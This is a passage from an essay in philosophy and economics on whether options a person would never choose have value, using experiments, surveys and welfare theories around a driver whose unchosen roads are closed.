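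This desire for control can affect people's choices even when a machine only makes recommendations. Grüner and Rohde, in *The Value of Choice*, suggest that if consumers value choosing, they might reject a recommender system's recommendation in favour of something they like less, even though no option has been removed.

This differs slightly from the driver's situation, because a principal who gives up the decision loses the project and effort she had picked as well as the options she had rejected. The method adjusts for the money she loses as a result. In the road example, this is like closing A, giving the driver an equally good journey on another road, and asking whether the driver still minds.

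### A guaranteed best card

Neri and Rommeswinkel's own experiment comes closer to closing B and C. They recruited 244 students in Cologne and put them in pairs for twenty rounds of a card game. In each round, one of two cards pays Player 1 a high amount and the other a low amount. Before knowing which card is which, Player 1 bids for the right to choose. The computer draws a price from 1 to 100 points, and if the bid is at least that high, Player 1 pays the price, sees which card pays more and chooses. Otherwise, Player 2 chooses, without knowing which card Player 1 would like.

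In one round the cards are worth 75 and 25 points. Player 1 gets 75 minus the price if they win the right, and otherwise has an even chance of 75 or 25, which averages 50. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should therefore bid 25. A cautious person would bid more to avoid the risk, so Neri and Rommeswinkel estimated each player's caution from separate lottery questions. Even after adjustment for caution, players overbid by about 20 per cent of the difference between the two cards, which in this round was a little under a euro at 12 points to the euro.

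In a third treatment, a Player 1 who won the bidding had no choice of card and simply received one that paid the high amount. If people had been paying for the freedom to choose, they should have bid less than in the first treatment. In most rounds they bid significantly more, and after adjusting for attitudes to risk, Neri and Rommeswinkel found no significant difference in overbidding.

They conclude that most people want decision rights because they dislike interference, which they define as another person's preferences affecting one's own outcome. Depending on the treatment and how interference was modelled, between 56 and 77 per cent of players behaved most like people with this motive. Bids did not differ significantly when winning also gave Player 1 influence over Player 2's payoff.

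The guaranteed card is like the controller that learns the driver's taste each morning and opens only the best road. The players seemed content with that arrangement, as long as they got it by outbidding someone who would otherwise have decided for them. This is some evidence against the view that people value having alternatives to their best option.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about the coastal road. By the time Player 1 chose, the only thing to consider was which card paid more, and more than 98 per cent of choices went to the card that paid the chooser more. The missing card was therefore a dominated option, like road D with its pointless barrier. Gustafsson and many of his opponents would expect people to pay nothing for it. A test of the value of B would need to offer the winner a second card that a sensible person might prefer, such as one with a different kind of prize.

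The comparison is also imprecise. Among the players whose behaviour best fitted a dislike of interference, overbidding averaged about 19 points in the round with cards worth 75 and 25. The estimated difference between having a choice and getting the card automatically was at most 1.5 points, but the standard error was around 4, so freedom of choice could still be worth several points.

Another difficulty is that in all three treatments Player 2 decided whenever Player 1 lost. People overbid by similar amounts whether or not the winner had a choice, as they would if they tended to bid too much in this kind of auction. A version in which chance picked the card for the loser would have helped to separate a dislike of interference from a habit of overbidding.

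Neri and Rommeswinkel point to other experiments that fit their explanation. In one by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. They bet on themselves more often than their own estimates of who would be right justified. But Ferreira and colleagues measured a premium that remained even when no other person could interfere. They suggest that the results may differ because of the order of events. Their principals had already made a decision and wanted to see it carried out, whereas Player 1 had to bid before there was a decision to make. If so, what people pay for depends on whether they have already decided, and neither amount shows what they would pay for freedom in general.

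### Paying to keep doors open

*Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) studied options that disappear through neglect, with nobody else ready to take over as in the experiments on decision rights. Players had 100 clicks to spend in three virtual rooms. Each click inside a room paid a random amount, and each move to another room used up a click without paying anything. For about half of the 157 players, the doors stayed open throughout. For the rest, the doors to the other two rooms shrank with every click, and a door vanished permanently if it was neglected for 15 clicks. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

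All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click and differed only in how much the payments varied. Players earned most by picking any room and staying there, so a player who had settled on one lost nothing, on average, when the other doors disappeared. Players with permanent doors moved between rooms 7.5 times on average and earned 8 per cent less than they would have by staying in one room. Players with vanishing doors moved 16.7 times and earned 14 per cent less. Since the whole game was worth about $3, the difference between the two groups' losses was less than 20 cents.

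At first, players didn't know that the rooms paid equally, so some exploration made sense. In a second experiment with 105 people, Shin and Ariely gave some players a practice game and told others that the averages were the same. Both groups moved between rooms less than uninformed players, but the threat of losing a door still made people move more, and the information did not significantly weaken this effect. The six groups were small, so a modest weakening could have gone unnoticed. Players who knew the averages might also have been looking for the room whose mix of high and low payments they liked best.

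Shin and Ariely considered two explanations. People might enjoy having several options, or they might dislike losing ones they already have. The last of their four experiments, on reactivating doors, gave initial evidence for the second.

The two explanations have different implications for the driver. Suppose one driver watches B and C close, and another moves to the town a year later, when only A is open. Both now have one road, so they are equally free by any measure that depends only on the option set. If people merely dislike losing options, only the first driver regrets the closures, and perhaps not for long. A welfarist can count that regret as a harm, but it isn't evidence that having three roads is better than having one.

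The game also supports a welfarist argument for removing options. Players locked in one room from the start would have earned more, on average, than players who could visit all three. The threat of closure cost players money because it drew them away from a room that was as good as any other. Similarly, if a controller closed any road the driver neglected for a month, the driver might take B every few weeks just to keep it open. Closing B at once would at least spare the driver those trips.

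### Menus worth less than their best item

Some people would rather not have the extra options. Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in *On Attitudes to Choice*, measured how much people value menus of different sizes and contents. On average, people valued a menu significantly less than its best item alone. According to an earlier version of the work, *On attitude towards choice*, the measure was the payment people would accept in place of a menu, and the setting was meant to exclude explanations such as the difficulty of a complicated choice.

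The options that lowered a menu's value here were ones that people ranked below the best item, so the finding bears directly on unchosen options. Subjects behaved as if removing these options helped. This contradicts the claim that unchosen options have value of their own. It also contradicts the indirect utility rule, under which removing them makes no difference, and Kreps's model of flexibility, under which removing them can never help.

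Ferreira suggests in *Freedom counts* that they may have feared making a mistake. Suppose the driver takes a wrong turning on one morning in ten and is then equally likely to end up on B or C. With all three roads open, the average journey is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 9.55. With only A open it is worth 10, so a driver who knows this would pay up to 0.45 to have the other roads closed.

If this explanation is right, people could still place some value on freedom of choice, because the price they put on a menu reflects all its advantages and disadvantages together. If having three roads were worth 0.2 to the driver for its own sake, the driver would still prefer to have only A, because the driver would lose more than that through mistakes. The experiment shows that the disadvantages of extra options outweighed the advantages for the average subject, but not how large either was.

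Temptation is another disadvantage of having more options. Séverine Toussaert (2018) tested Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation by letting people choose between menus. Ferreira reports that she found more than a quarter preferred to have tempting options removed. This supports the idea that some people benefit from losing an option they would not choose. But a larger share did not show this preference, so a controller that applied one policy to everybody would get it wrong for many of them.

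### Who removed the options

Someone who asks for a smaller menu has not obviously become less free. A driver who can choose between having all three roads and having only A can still ask for all three and take B to work. As Ferreira notes, letting subjects choose their own menus leaves their freedom unaffected overall. Toussaert's subjects gave up options themselves, whereas in the original example someone else removes the driver's options. People who would willingly give up an option may still object when someone else removes it.

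The experiments on decision rights avoid this problem because another player can take control, but the subject could also lose their best outcome. Kosfeld and Falk's game comes closest to having both features, since someone else removes options that a generous agent would not have used. However, it measures how much the agent then gives, not how much the agent would pay to get the lost options back.

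People's reasons for paying to keep control are also hard to identify. Bartling and colleagues' method accounts for one kind of distrust, because the principal can require any level of effort before handing over the decision. It accounts less well for mistakes. If a principal cautiously asks for more effort than she needs, the lottery for giving up control becomes more attractive, and the calculation counts her caution as a preference for control. Habit could have the same effect. People who keep control of their decisions outside the laboratory often do better, and they may continue to do so in a game where keeping control costs them money.

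Shin and Ariely's players were told to earn as much as they could, but they earned less than they could have because they used extra moves to keep doors open. That looks like a mistake, unless keeping the doors open was worth the lost cents to them. An experimenter could test this by showing players exactly how much money their extra moves had cost and letting them play again. If some still kept every door open, that would be stronger evidence that they valued doing so.

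In a closer test of the driver's case, the experimenter would first find out which of several options a person likes best, using alternatives that other people sensibly prefer. The experimenter would then guarantee the favourite, remove the others without asking, and see what the person would pay to get them back. But the person can't name a price without knowing that the options have gone, and by then they may feel distrusted or regret the loss, so the experiment can't put a price on a closure that the driver never hears about.

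## Surveys that ask people to compare sets of options

Even if the driver never hears about a closure, someone who knows about it can judge whether the driver has lost anything. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira and four other economists asked 4,902 people in ten countries a question of this kind. They collected the answers in March 2021, reported them in 2023 and published a revised version with the same main results in 2025.

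### Two patients and their hospitals

Respondents read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who are identical in every respect. Each needs a low-risk operation and four days in hospital to recover, and can use only the hospitals on his insurance plan. Each hospital has two scores out of 100, one for its staff other than doctors and one for comfort. The surgery is equally good everywhere, so the choice of hospital won't affect either man's health. Respondents compare 15 pairs of plans, with at most three hospitals on each plan. For each pair, they say which man has more freedom of choice, which hospital is best, and which man has the better insurance plan, all things considered.

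Suppose a respondent says that Mr Yellow has more freedom than Mr Green, but that his best hospital is no better than Mr Green's. Under the indirect utility rule, Mr Yellow's plan can't be better. If the respondent still says it is better, Ferreira's team takes this as a sign that the respondent values freedom intrinsically. The team calls the comparisons in which this could happen "relevant cases".

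In seven of the comparisons, one man can choose from all the hospitals available to the other, plus one more. Likewise, a driver with three open roads has every option of a driver who has only road A. The table lists the staff score first, then the comfort score. The remaining respondents considered the two plans equally good.

| Hospitals on both plans | Extra hospital | More freedom with it | Better plan with it | Better plan without it |
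|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/75 | 71/89 | 78.6% | 60.0% | 7.8% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | 80/75 | 75.3% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| 69/91, 71/89 | 70/90 | 72.9% | 52.2% | 8.1% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | 68/88 | 66.9% | 40.7% | 14.5% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | 60/60 | 63.9% | 35.6% | 18.8% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | 20/30 | 55.2% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| 80/75, 95/95 | 71/89 | 67.6% | 25.2% | 10.5% |

In the first three rows, a sensible patient could prefer the extra hospital, so it resembles the coastal road B. In the last four, a hospital on both plans beats it on both scores, so it is a dominated option, like road D. In every row, most people thought the longer list gave more freedom, even when the extra hospital was dreadful. But a majority thought the longer list made a better plan only in the first three rows. For the dreadful hospital, slightly more people thought the plan was better without it than with it.

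The same hospital, 71/89, is in the first and last rows. When the only alternative had better staff but less comfort, 60 per cent thought that adding 71/89 improved the plan. When a 95/95 hospital was already available, only about 25 per cent did. The share who thought that adding it increased freedom fell much less, from 78.6 to 67.6 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because the first patient gains a second hospital and the other gains a third. So people roughly distinguish between unchosen and dominated options when they judge the plans, but mostly ignore that distinction when they judge freedom.

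The rows most like the coastal road are also the hardest to interpret, partly because some respondents simply liked the extra hospital best. Among relevant cases in the first row where respondents thought the two plans' best hospitals equally good, 69 per cent still counted as signs of intrinsic value. But these respondents didn't know whether Mr Yellow cared more about staff or comfort, and may have wanted him to have both hospitals for that reason. Ferreira's team accepts that this preference for flexibility, which Kreps modelled, could explain the first three rows. It can't explain the last four, because nobody who cares about staff and comfort would prefer the extra hospital. The comparisons that rule out uncertainty about taste therefore involve options like D, which many defenders of freedom consider worthless.

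### How many people value freedom for itself

The average respondent faced about seven relevant cases and valued freedom for its own sake in 48 per cent of them. More than 80 per cent of respondents did so at least once.

That second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who gave freedom no intrinsic value, but mistakenly answered as if they did one time in ten, would have a 52 per cent chance of giving such an answer at least once in seven cases. They would have less than a 3 per cent chance of giving three or more, yet 58 per cent of the people who faced any relevant case did. Ferreira's team also argues that careless answers would hide an intrinsic value for freedom more often than they would falsely suggest one.

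More seriously, the test also counts people who said that the *shorter* list gave more freedom and was the better plan. In the row with the dreadful hospital, 49 per cent of relevant cases passed the test, or about 34 per cent of all respondents, but only 24.6 per cent of all respondents preferred the longer plan. At least a quarter of those who passed must therefore have preferred the shorter one, presumably because they objected to the hospital rather than because they welcomed more choice. For each of the other three dominated hospitals, the same calculation gives a minimum below 10 per cent, so the problem is probably smaller there.

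Some comparisons tested whether people would trade quality for freedom. One man could choose among hospitals scoring 79/90, 77/91 and 80/87, while the other had only an 81/92 hospital, which was better than all three. This is like closing roads A, B and C after building E, which every rational driver prefers. About 29 per cent of respondents thought the plan with three hospitals was better, and 52 per cent preferred the plan with one. When the three hospitals were much worse, at 70/70, 50/71 and 72/65, support for that plan fell to 16 per cent. So a sizeable minority will give up a little quality for more choice, but few will give up a lot. Gustafsson allowed that someone who believes choice has intrinsic value might reasonably give up a little.

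### Sorting people by the rule they seem to follow

Ferreira's team also listed 23 rules from the theoretical literature and worked out how somebody following each rule would answer all 15 comparisons. They then assigned each person the rule that best explained that person's answers, once for freedom and once for the plans. The method assumes that people follow their rule most of the time and otherwise pick one of the three possible answers at random. Somebody whose answers match the counting rule on 13 of the 15 comparisons gets an error rate of 0.2, because a person who guessed on three comparisons would, on average, match the rule on one of them by luck and miss it on the other two.

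| Type of rule | Freedom | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the number of hospitals | 68% | 16% |
| Mainly the best hospital | 11% | 37% |
| What people might reasonably prefer | 3% | 16% |
| Other rules | 18% | 31% |

For freedom, 38 per cent of respondents fitted the plain counting rule, and the average error rate was 0.21. Counting was not just a quick way to finish the survey, since the fastest quarter of respondents were less likely to use it. For the plans, the most common single rule was indirect utility, but only 14 per cent of people fitted it. The average error rate was 0.30, so these judgements were harder to describe with any rule on the list. (Random answers would have given 0.70.)

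Hardly anyone judged freedom by what reasonable people might prefer, although a rule needs that information to treat roads B and D differently. This doesn't refute the philosophers who recommend such rules, because they could say that the public uses "freedom" to mean the number of options and recognises the difference in value when asked which plan is better.

Respondents also disagreed about one of the conditions in Gustafsson's paradox, that having only one option never gives more freedom of choice than having only a different one. When each man had only one hospital, one scoring 80/80 and the other 60/60, 55 per cent said the men were equally free. But 42 per cent said the man with the better hospital was freer, much as Sen did when he compared walking home with hopping. They may have had Sen's wider sense of freedom in mind, so we can't conclude that they reject the condition as Gustafsson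 meant it.

### What respondents may have had in mind

When the question about freedom came before the one about the best hospital, 42 per cent of people fitted the counting rule for freedom, compared with 34 per cent when it came after. The question about the plans always came last, because Ferreira's team wanted people to have considered both freedom and quality before making an overall judgement. But somebody who has just said that Mr Yellow is freer may feel that they should give this some weight in that judgement, and switching the first two questions doesn't remove that pressure. A version without the freedom question would show how often people think of freedom unprompted.

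People may also have imagined practical benefits that the survey didn't mention. A longer list might include a hospital closer to home. Ferreira's team doubts that anyone would want a 20/30 hospital for that reason, and nearly half the relevant cases in that row still passed the team's test, though the figure includes people who preferred the shorter list. Someone who thinks the other hospitals might be full could also value a 60/60 hospital as insurance, even though nobody would choose it while the others had beds.

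The respondents were judging somebody else's choice and had nothing at stake. In Le Lec and Tarroux's laboratory experiment, by contrast, people valued their own menus less than the best item alone. Ferreira's team suggests that the results differ partly because the psychological burden of choosing is more obvious to people who have to choose. *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), an experiment on people's own choices, found that most preferred to choose for themselves but a significant minority were averse to it, though people in that minority might still want Mr Yellow to have more options.

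The spectators agreed more across countries than choosers seem to. In every country, spectators most often judged freedom by rules based on the number of hospitals, with shares from 57 per cent in Japan and China to 81 per cent in Portugal. The average number of signs of intrinsic value ranged only from 2.9 in France to 4.0 in Turkey. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice of Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) measured how much people in nine countries want to make their own choices when choosing brings no other benefit. This preference was widespread but differed starkly between countries. Valuing more options for a stranger may be a different attitude from wanting to decide for oneself.

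Nobody took a hospital away from Mr Green, so the respondents, who were spectators, can't have been reacting to distrust or to the pain of loss, as participants in the experiments may have been. The survey therefore compares the option sets themselves. For the same reason, it provides no evidence about whether people would object if a controller removed a hospital that Mr Green already had.

We also can't tell how the results extend to longer lists. The nested comparisons added at most one hospital, going from one to two or from two to three. Ferreira's team applies the findings to policies such as the British health service's, which has at various times offered patients between one and five hospitals. A city with forty roads to the same office is different, since the fortieth road may add nothing that anyone cares about.

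### Options compared with health, family and happiness

Even if people value options, they may value them much less than other things. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compared them directly by asking about 4,600 Americans to make hypothetical choices between two lives that differed in a few ways over the next four years. For example, one life might offer somewhat better health and the other much better sleep. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each of more than a hundred aspects of life.

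Having plenty of options in life, and being free to choose between them, ranked ninth of 108 aspects. Its weight was 0.32, meaning that moving a large advantage in options from one life to the other shifted the average answer by 32 per cent of the scale. The well-being of oneself and one's family ranked first, at 0.46. Life satisfaction ranked eleventh, at 0.31, which is too close to the estimate for options to place one reliably above the other. People over 45 ranked options fifth and younger people ranked them 35th, though the sample was not representative of the country.

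When the respondents also voted on imaginary national policies, options ranked first of the 108, with a weight of 0.35, while life satisfaction dropped to 53rd. Only a separate item about freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power scored higher. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people voting on policy favour wider choice because it spares them from picking outcomes for others. If so, part of the weight comes from not knowing what other people want, and the weight would shrink if a controller could find out.

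The instructions said that anything not listed was the same in both lives. Taken literally, this means that extra options would not have made the respondents any healthier or happier, which brings the question close to the driver's case. But it is hard to imagine having many more possibilities without life being better in some other way, and most people probably pictured themselves taking some of the new options. The wording also combines having options with being free to choose among them, so we can't tell how much each matters, let alone how much people value options they are certain never to use.

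### Feeling free and being satisfied

Other surveys ask people in many countries how free they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives, then test whether the answers are correlated. Even a strong correlation would provide little evidence about whether removing options people would not choose reduces their freedom.

Drivers in a town where roads A, B and C are open might feel freer and more satisfied than drivers in a town where only C is open. But they also get 10 from the journey while the others get 4, so the whole difference in satisfaction could come from losing A. To isolate the effect of the unchosen roads, we would need to compare drivers who all have A but differ in whether they also have B and C. Questions about how free people feel don't separate these groups. A driver who doesn't know that the other roads have closed would also give the same answer as before.

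The correlation could also arise because contented people notice fewer obstacles, or because something else, such as good health or a secure income, makes people both freer and more satisfied. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out that people can differ in how much they have of something because of their circumstances or their tastes. One person may have many options because they grew up in a rich city, and another because they cared enough about keeping options open to turn down a secure job. A study that compares only how free the two feel would treat them alike, although the second gave up something for their options and the first may not have.

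Life satisfaction may also leave out some of what people want from freedom. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked people which of two situations they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. The answers usually matched. Where they differed, one factor that helped explain the choice was how much control people expected to have over their lives. If people want control beyond the satisfaction it brings, the lack of a correlation wouldn't show that options are worthless either.

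The hospital survey avoids most of these problems by holding the best hospital fixed, but its question about the "best insurance plan" is ambiguous. A respondent who prefers the longer list might think that Mr Yellow is better off for having a choice. Another might think that he is no better off, but that his situation is better because he is freer. Only the second view conflicts with pure welfarism, but both lead to the same answer. Either way, the responses show that a policy of keeping options open would be popular. Somebody who thinks the extra hospital is worthless can reply that most people are mistaken, but would have to explain why.

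## Whether theories of welfare can count the loss

Someone who thinks only well-being matters can object to closing roads B and C if it makes the driver worse off. Whether it does depends on what well-being is, and the main theories disagree about that.

To compare them, imagine two drivers, Nadia and Omar, who live in similar towns. Every morning for thirty years, each considers roads A, B and C, decides on A and enjoys the drive equally. But in Omar's town, somebody has closed B and C, and he never finds out. If Omar is worse off than Nadia, it can't be because of anything he felt or decided.

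### Two drivers who feel the same

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain affect how well off a person is. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by how long and how intense they are, and John Stuart Mill added their quality. Nadia and Omar match in all three respects, so hedonists have to call them equally well off. Some philosophers hold that only conscious experience can benefit a person, but that pleasure isn't the only thing that can make it valuable. They have to reach the same conclusion, because the two drivers' experiences feel the same in every way.

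Many people reject hedonism because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could give its user the experience of writing a great novel without the user knowing it was an illusion. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. Omar's illusion is much smaller, because he really drives to work and is wrong only about whether he could have gone another way. A person could therefore refuse the machine and still think that Omar has lost nothing.

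A hedonist could distinguish the drivers by claiming that declining a real coastal road is a different experience from declining an imaginary one, even if the two feel identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has this reply to a similar claim about the experience machine: if a fact the person can't detect can change an experience's content, why couldn't it also affect its value directly? A hedonist who accepts that such facts can directly affect value has more or less abandoned hedonism.

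The hedonist would do better to admit that Omar's situation seems worse and argue that this impression is mistaken. People often get more pleasure from things they value for their own sake than from pursuing pleasure directly. Those who care about actually having alternatives tend to protect them, and this usually makes them happier because real controllers make mistakes. The sense that losing alternatives is bad could therefore be useful in general but wrong in Omar's case.

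If Omar learned about the closure and resented it, a hedonist could count the resentment. Mill suggests a less obvious harm in *On Liberty*. He argues that people exercise perception and judgement only in making choices, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Somebody might be "guided in some good path" without them, but Mill asks what that person would be worth as a human being. He also says restraint "dulls and blunts the whole nature" of a person who acquiesces in it.

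Omar escapes this harm because he doesn't know about the restraint. He still weighs the coast against the shorter drive, so he gets as much practice as Nadia. A driver who knows that only A is open has nothing to weigh. By Mill's argument, announcing the closure therefore damages the driver's judgement more than hiding it does, although most people would think worse of the secret closure. The damage can also occur with every road open, since Mill thinks that a person who does something merely because it is customary makes no choice.

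People's judgement will not weaken because they no longer choose their road to work, but it might if a controller also took over their decisions about jobs, friends and politics. Even then, a hedonist can count weaker judgement as a loss only if it makes life less pleasant, which it may never do if the controller keeps deciding well. Mill's question about a person's worth concerns more than pleasure.

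### Wanting to have the other roads

On a desire theory, people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. A desire is fulfilled if what the person wants is actually the case, whether or not they know it. A desire theorist can therefore explain what is wrong with the experience machine, because its user wanted to write a great novel and hasn't written one. For the same reason, a desire theorist can count the closure of an option as a loss even if nobody notices it.

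If Omar wants only to get to work by the road he likes best, he has everything he wants and is as well off as Nadia. But if he also wants to be *able* to drive along the coast, the closure frustrates that desire even though he never finds out. If the drive along A counts for 10 and having alternatives counts for 1, Nadia's total is 11 and Omar's is 10. A pure welfarist can accept this as a real loss. Unlike the loss of expected welfare in Kreps's model, it doesn't depend on any chance that Omar will use the other roads. The surveys suggest that many people want to have options.

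However, this also changes the case. If Omar ranks "A with the others open" above "A alone", the closure has taken away the outcome he liked best. It seemed to preserve his optimum only because we had ranked only the roads. If he doesn't care whether the others are open, the closure does preserve his optimum, and on this theory he has lost nothing. So a desire theorist can never say that someone was harmed by losing options they would not have chosen and did not care about having.

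Perhaps Omar would care if he thought about it. The Encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but chooses to stay because he has no conception of either life. Since his life might have gone better outside, some desire theorists look instead at what people would want if fully informed.

Even on this version, as the Encyclopedia points out, a desire theorist should require that the person actually have the desire. If Omar would want alternatives after reflection but doesn't want them now, reopening B does not yet benefit him. Anyone who thinks it already benefits him is treating alternatives as good for him whatever he wants, and so holds an objective list theory.

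A more general reason to look beyond desires is that people usually want things because they think those things are good, not the other way round. If Omar wants alternatives because he believes they would improve his life, a desire theorist counts their loss without asking whether unused alternatives do make a life better, which is what we wanted to know.

### Autonomy as part of a good life

If an objective list includes knowledge, Omar is slightly worse off than Nadia because he is wrong about the roads. But this loss comes from the secrecy, since telling him the truth would remove it even if the roads stayed closed.

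Autonomy is more relevant. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, assumes that leading one's life on one's own terms makes one better off in at least one respect, and asks what options this requires. One of his examples is almost the same as Omar's. A person weighs the options she thinks she has and picks the one she thinks best, then learns that it was the only one and judges that her choice lacked something significant. Wall concludes that autonomy depends partly on what people could have done if they had decided differently. On this view, Omar has less autonomy than Nadia.

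Her reaction may have other causes. She might be annoyed at having been wrong, or she might want to have options, which a desire theorist could count too. It's easier to share her judgement if we imagine she was choosing a career or a husband rather than a road.

The philosopher Joseph Raz sets less demanding conditions for autonomy. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list them as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz illustrates the second with a man who has fallen into a pit, has only trivial choices there, and so cannot lead a life of his own. For Raz, a range is adequate if it lets a person use the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, such as the capacities to move around, imagine things and feel affection, and also lets them decline to develop any of these.

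Omar has an adequate range of options, because he still has many decisions to make at work even though only one road leads there. So even if autonomy is on the list of welfare goods, Raz's second condition gives us no reason to think that closing roads B and C has harmed him.

A threshold like this gives strange results when an optimiser removes options gradually. If twenty careers are enough and a city offers a hundred, the optimiser can remove eighty without making anybody's range inadequate, but removing one more matters. The independence condition may cover some of the earlier losses, because a controller that arranges people's lives can subject them to its will while leaving them plenty to choose from. In *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, David Enoch argues that Raz's account is deeply relational, so that how other people treat the person matters. Wall, by contrast, thinks that whether an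 option disappears through somebody's interference or through natural causes matters less than people suppose.

Wall also objects to settling for an adequate range of options. Suppose Henry has an adequate range, and we could give him another option that would interest him. If we care about his autonomy, we have a reason to do so. Wall doesn't conclude that more options are always better, because some tempt people away from their own plans, and people sometimes need to close off options themselves, as they do when they marry. He wants each person to have the range that is best for them, which depends a good deal on what they care about.

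This makes the verdict on Omar less certain. Wall pays particular attention to *vital* options, which people need to live the life they have chosen. If the market drives family farms out of business, a man who has built his life around one loses more than a neighbour who never wanted to farm. By this reasoning, losing A would matter much more to Omar than losing B. And since options that don't engage a person don't contribute to their autonomy, the closure harms Omar most if the coast appeals to him every morning and hardly at all if he never thinks about it.

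A list theory can also give choice too much weight. G. A. Cohen accused Amartya Sen of an "athletic" image of people, on which life is valuable only so far as they actively choose most of what happens to them. Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) defends Sen against this charge. It would be odd to think that clean tap water does people little good because they didn't choose it. A list theorist can avoid this problem by treating autonomy as one good among several, as Wall does. People can then be better off with clean water and no choice of supplier than with a choice of dirty wells.

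Critics also call objective list theories elitist, because they imply that something can benefit people who neither want it nor enjoy it. A hybrid theory avoids this objection by counting only goods that people also want or enjoy. It also has an advantage here that neither parent theory has. Suppose Omar wants both the coastal road and road D, with its pointless ten-minute barrier, to be open. On this theory, closing the coastal road harms him but closing road D doesn't, because only the coastal road is worth having. The drawback is that if Omar doesn't care about either road, he again loses nothing.

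### Fasting and starving

Sen's best-known argument for looking at people's alternatives compares two equally undernourished people, one who has no food and one who has food but is fasting for religious reasons. Silva-Leander (2011) recounts Sen's complaint that existing consequentialist ways of evaluating societies missed this difference because they left out what else people could have done.

Sen's *capability approach* is meant to correct this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* explains that the approach considers both what people achieve (their functionings) and their effective freedom to achieve things (their capability). The two people have the same nutrition but different capabilities. According to ODI, a development think tank, Sen thinks welfarist information is too narrow to reflect the intrinsic value of freedom.

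The fasting person's food resembles road B, because it is available and unchosen. But the starving person, who presumably wants to eat and has lost his best option, isn't much like Omar. A closer parallel is a believer who begins a fast without knowing that thieves have emptied her larder. She goes hungry for the sake of her faith and resists food that she believes is in the next room. Most people would say that she is fasting. If so, the important difference between fasting and starving is mostly why the person doesn't eat. Sen's example shows that we need to know more than how much somebody ate, but not that an unnoticed lack of alternatives makes a person worse off.

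Sen also proposes including the alternatives in the description of what happened. He distinguishes a *culmination outcome*, which is only the final result, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which includes how it came about and what else the person could have chosen. Both drivers have the same culmination outcome, a journey along A. Their comprehensive outcomes are different:

- Nadia takes A from {A, B, C}.
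- Omar takes A from {A}.

Someone who judges situations only by their outcomes can now say that Nadia's is better.

The objection is that such a theory can be made to fit any judgement whatever. Let w(x, S) be the value of taking option x from set S, and suppose that a set is worth as much as the best comprehensive outcome it offers:

V(S) = max w(x, S), for x in S

This formula can reproduce any ranking of sets, although it looks like the indirect utility rule, by which B and C are worth nothing to the driver. We only have to give every option in a set the value we want the set to have. If w(x, S) is the number of options in S, whatever x is, the formula gives Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. If w(x, S) is minus that number, smaller sets are always better. The claim that a set is worth as much as its best outcome ruled out most views about freedom before we let an outcome's value depend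 on the set, but it no longer rules out any.

A defender can reply that the description should include only differences that a reasonable person could care about. People care whether they fasted or starved, and some care whether they rejected the coast. Nobody has a reason to care whether they rejected a pointless barrier, or whether the person who closed the road was left-handed. With this restriction, the theory has content again, because it implies that closing D makes no difference.

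The reply is a good one, but it moves the argument elsewhere. We now need to know which differences are worth caring about, and the longer description only records our answer. Gustafsson makes a related point about the fasting example. Even if we call fasting and starving different options, the difference in value still comes from what each person could have chosen instead. (Anyone who says which alternatives add value will also have to deal with his theorem.)

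The new description also does not make the difference a difference in welfare, because Nadia's outcome could be better than Omar's even if she is no better off than he is.

### People who like what they have come to want

Suppose a campaign persuades a third driver, Petra, to prefer road C, and she takes it happily for the next thirty years. Her loss is still hard to detect, even though her behaviour has changed and Omar's has not. Like Omar, she would say nothing was wrong if asked. If C gives her as much pleasure as A used to, a hedonist would find no loss. If well-being depends on her present desires, she has lost nothing, because she has everything she wants.

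The political theorist Jon Elster discusses this kind of problem in *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983). In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would conclude that the fox loses nothing by being excluded from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't reach them, so his preference is adaptive, like Bob's preference for farming after the ban on teaching medicine. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster means an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

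Elster thinks the utilitarian theory fails here in two ways. If people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy them wouldn't help us decide what to do. And satisfying an adaptive preference doesn't seem good enough, since the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

A welfarist could respond by not counting the satisfaction of adaptive preferences. This rule would capture the fox's loss but not Omar's, because Omar preferred A before anybody closed B and C. It might not capture Petra's either, since nobody took A away from her and she had no discomfort to relieve. The rule would have to cover manipulation as well.

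Such a rule would also be hard to apply. Everybody has limited options and learns to like some of those they have, so ignoring every preference with this history would leave few to count. The rule might be used to justify a great deal of interference, on the grounds that people's wishes were not really their own. Many of these preferences are also sensible. A man who stopped wanting to be an astronaut when he realised he would never be one may be right to enjoy teaching. We could ask whether people still endorse a preference once they know how they formed it, but a thorough enough campaign could influence that judgement as well.

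Another response is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. The Encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a person has a free and reliable supply of a drug and wakes every morning with a strong desire for it. Taking it brings no pleasure, but going without it brings severe suffering. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, taking up the drug would improve the person's life by adding 365 satisfied desires a year. But if the person would prefer not to become an addict, giving that preference priority can explain why the drug is bad for them.

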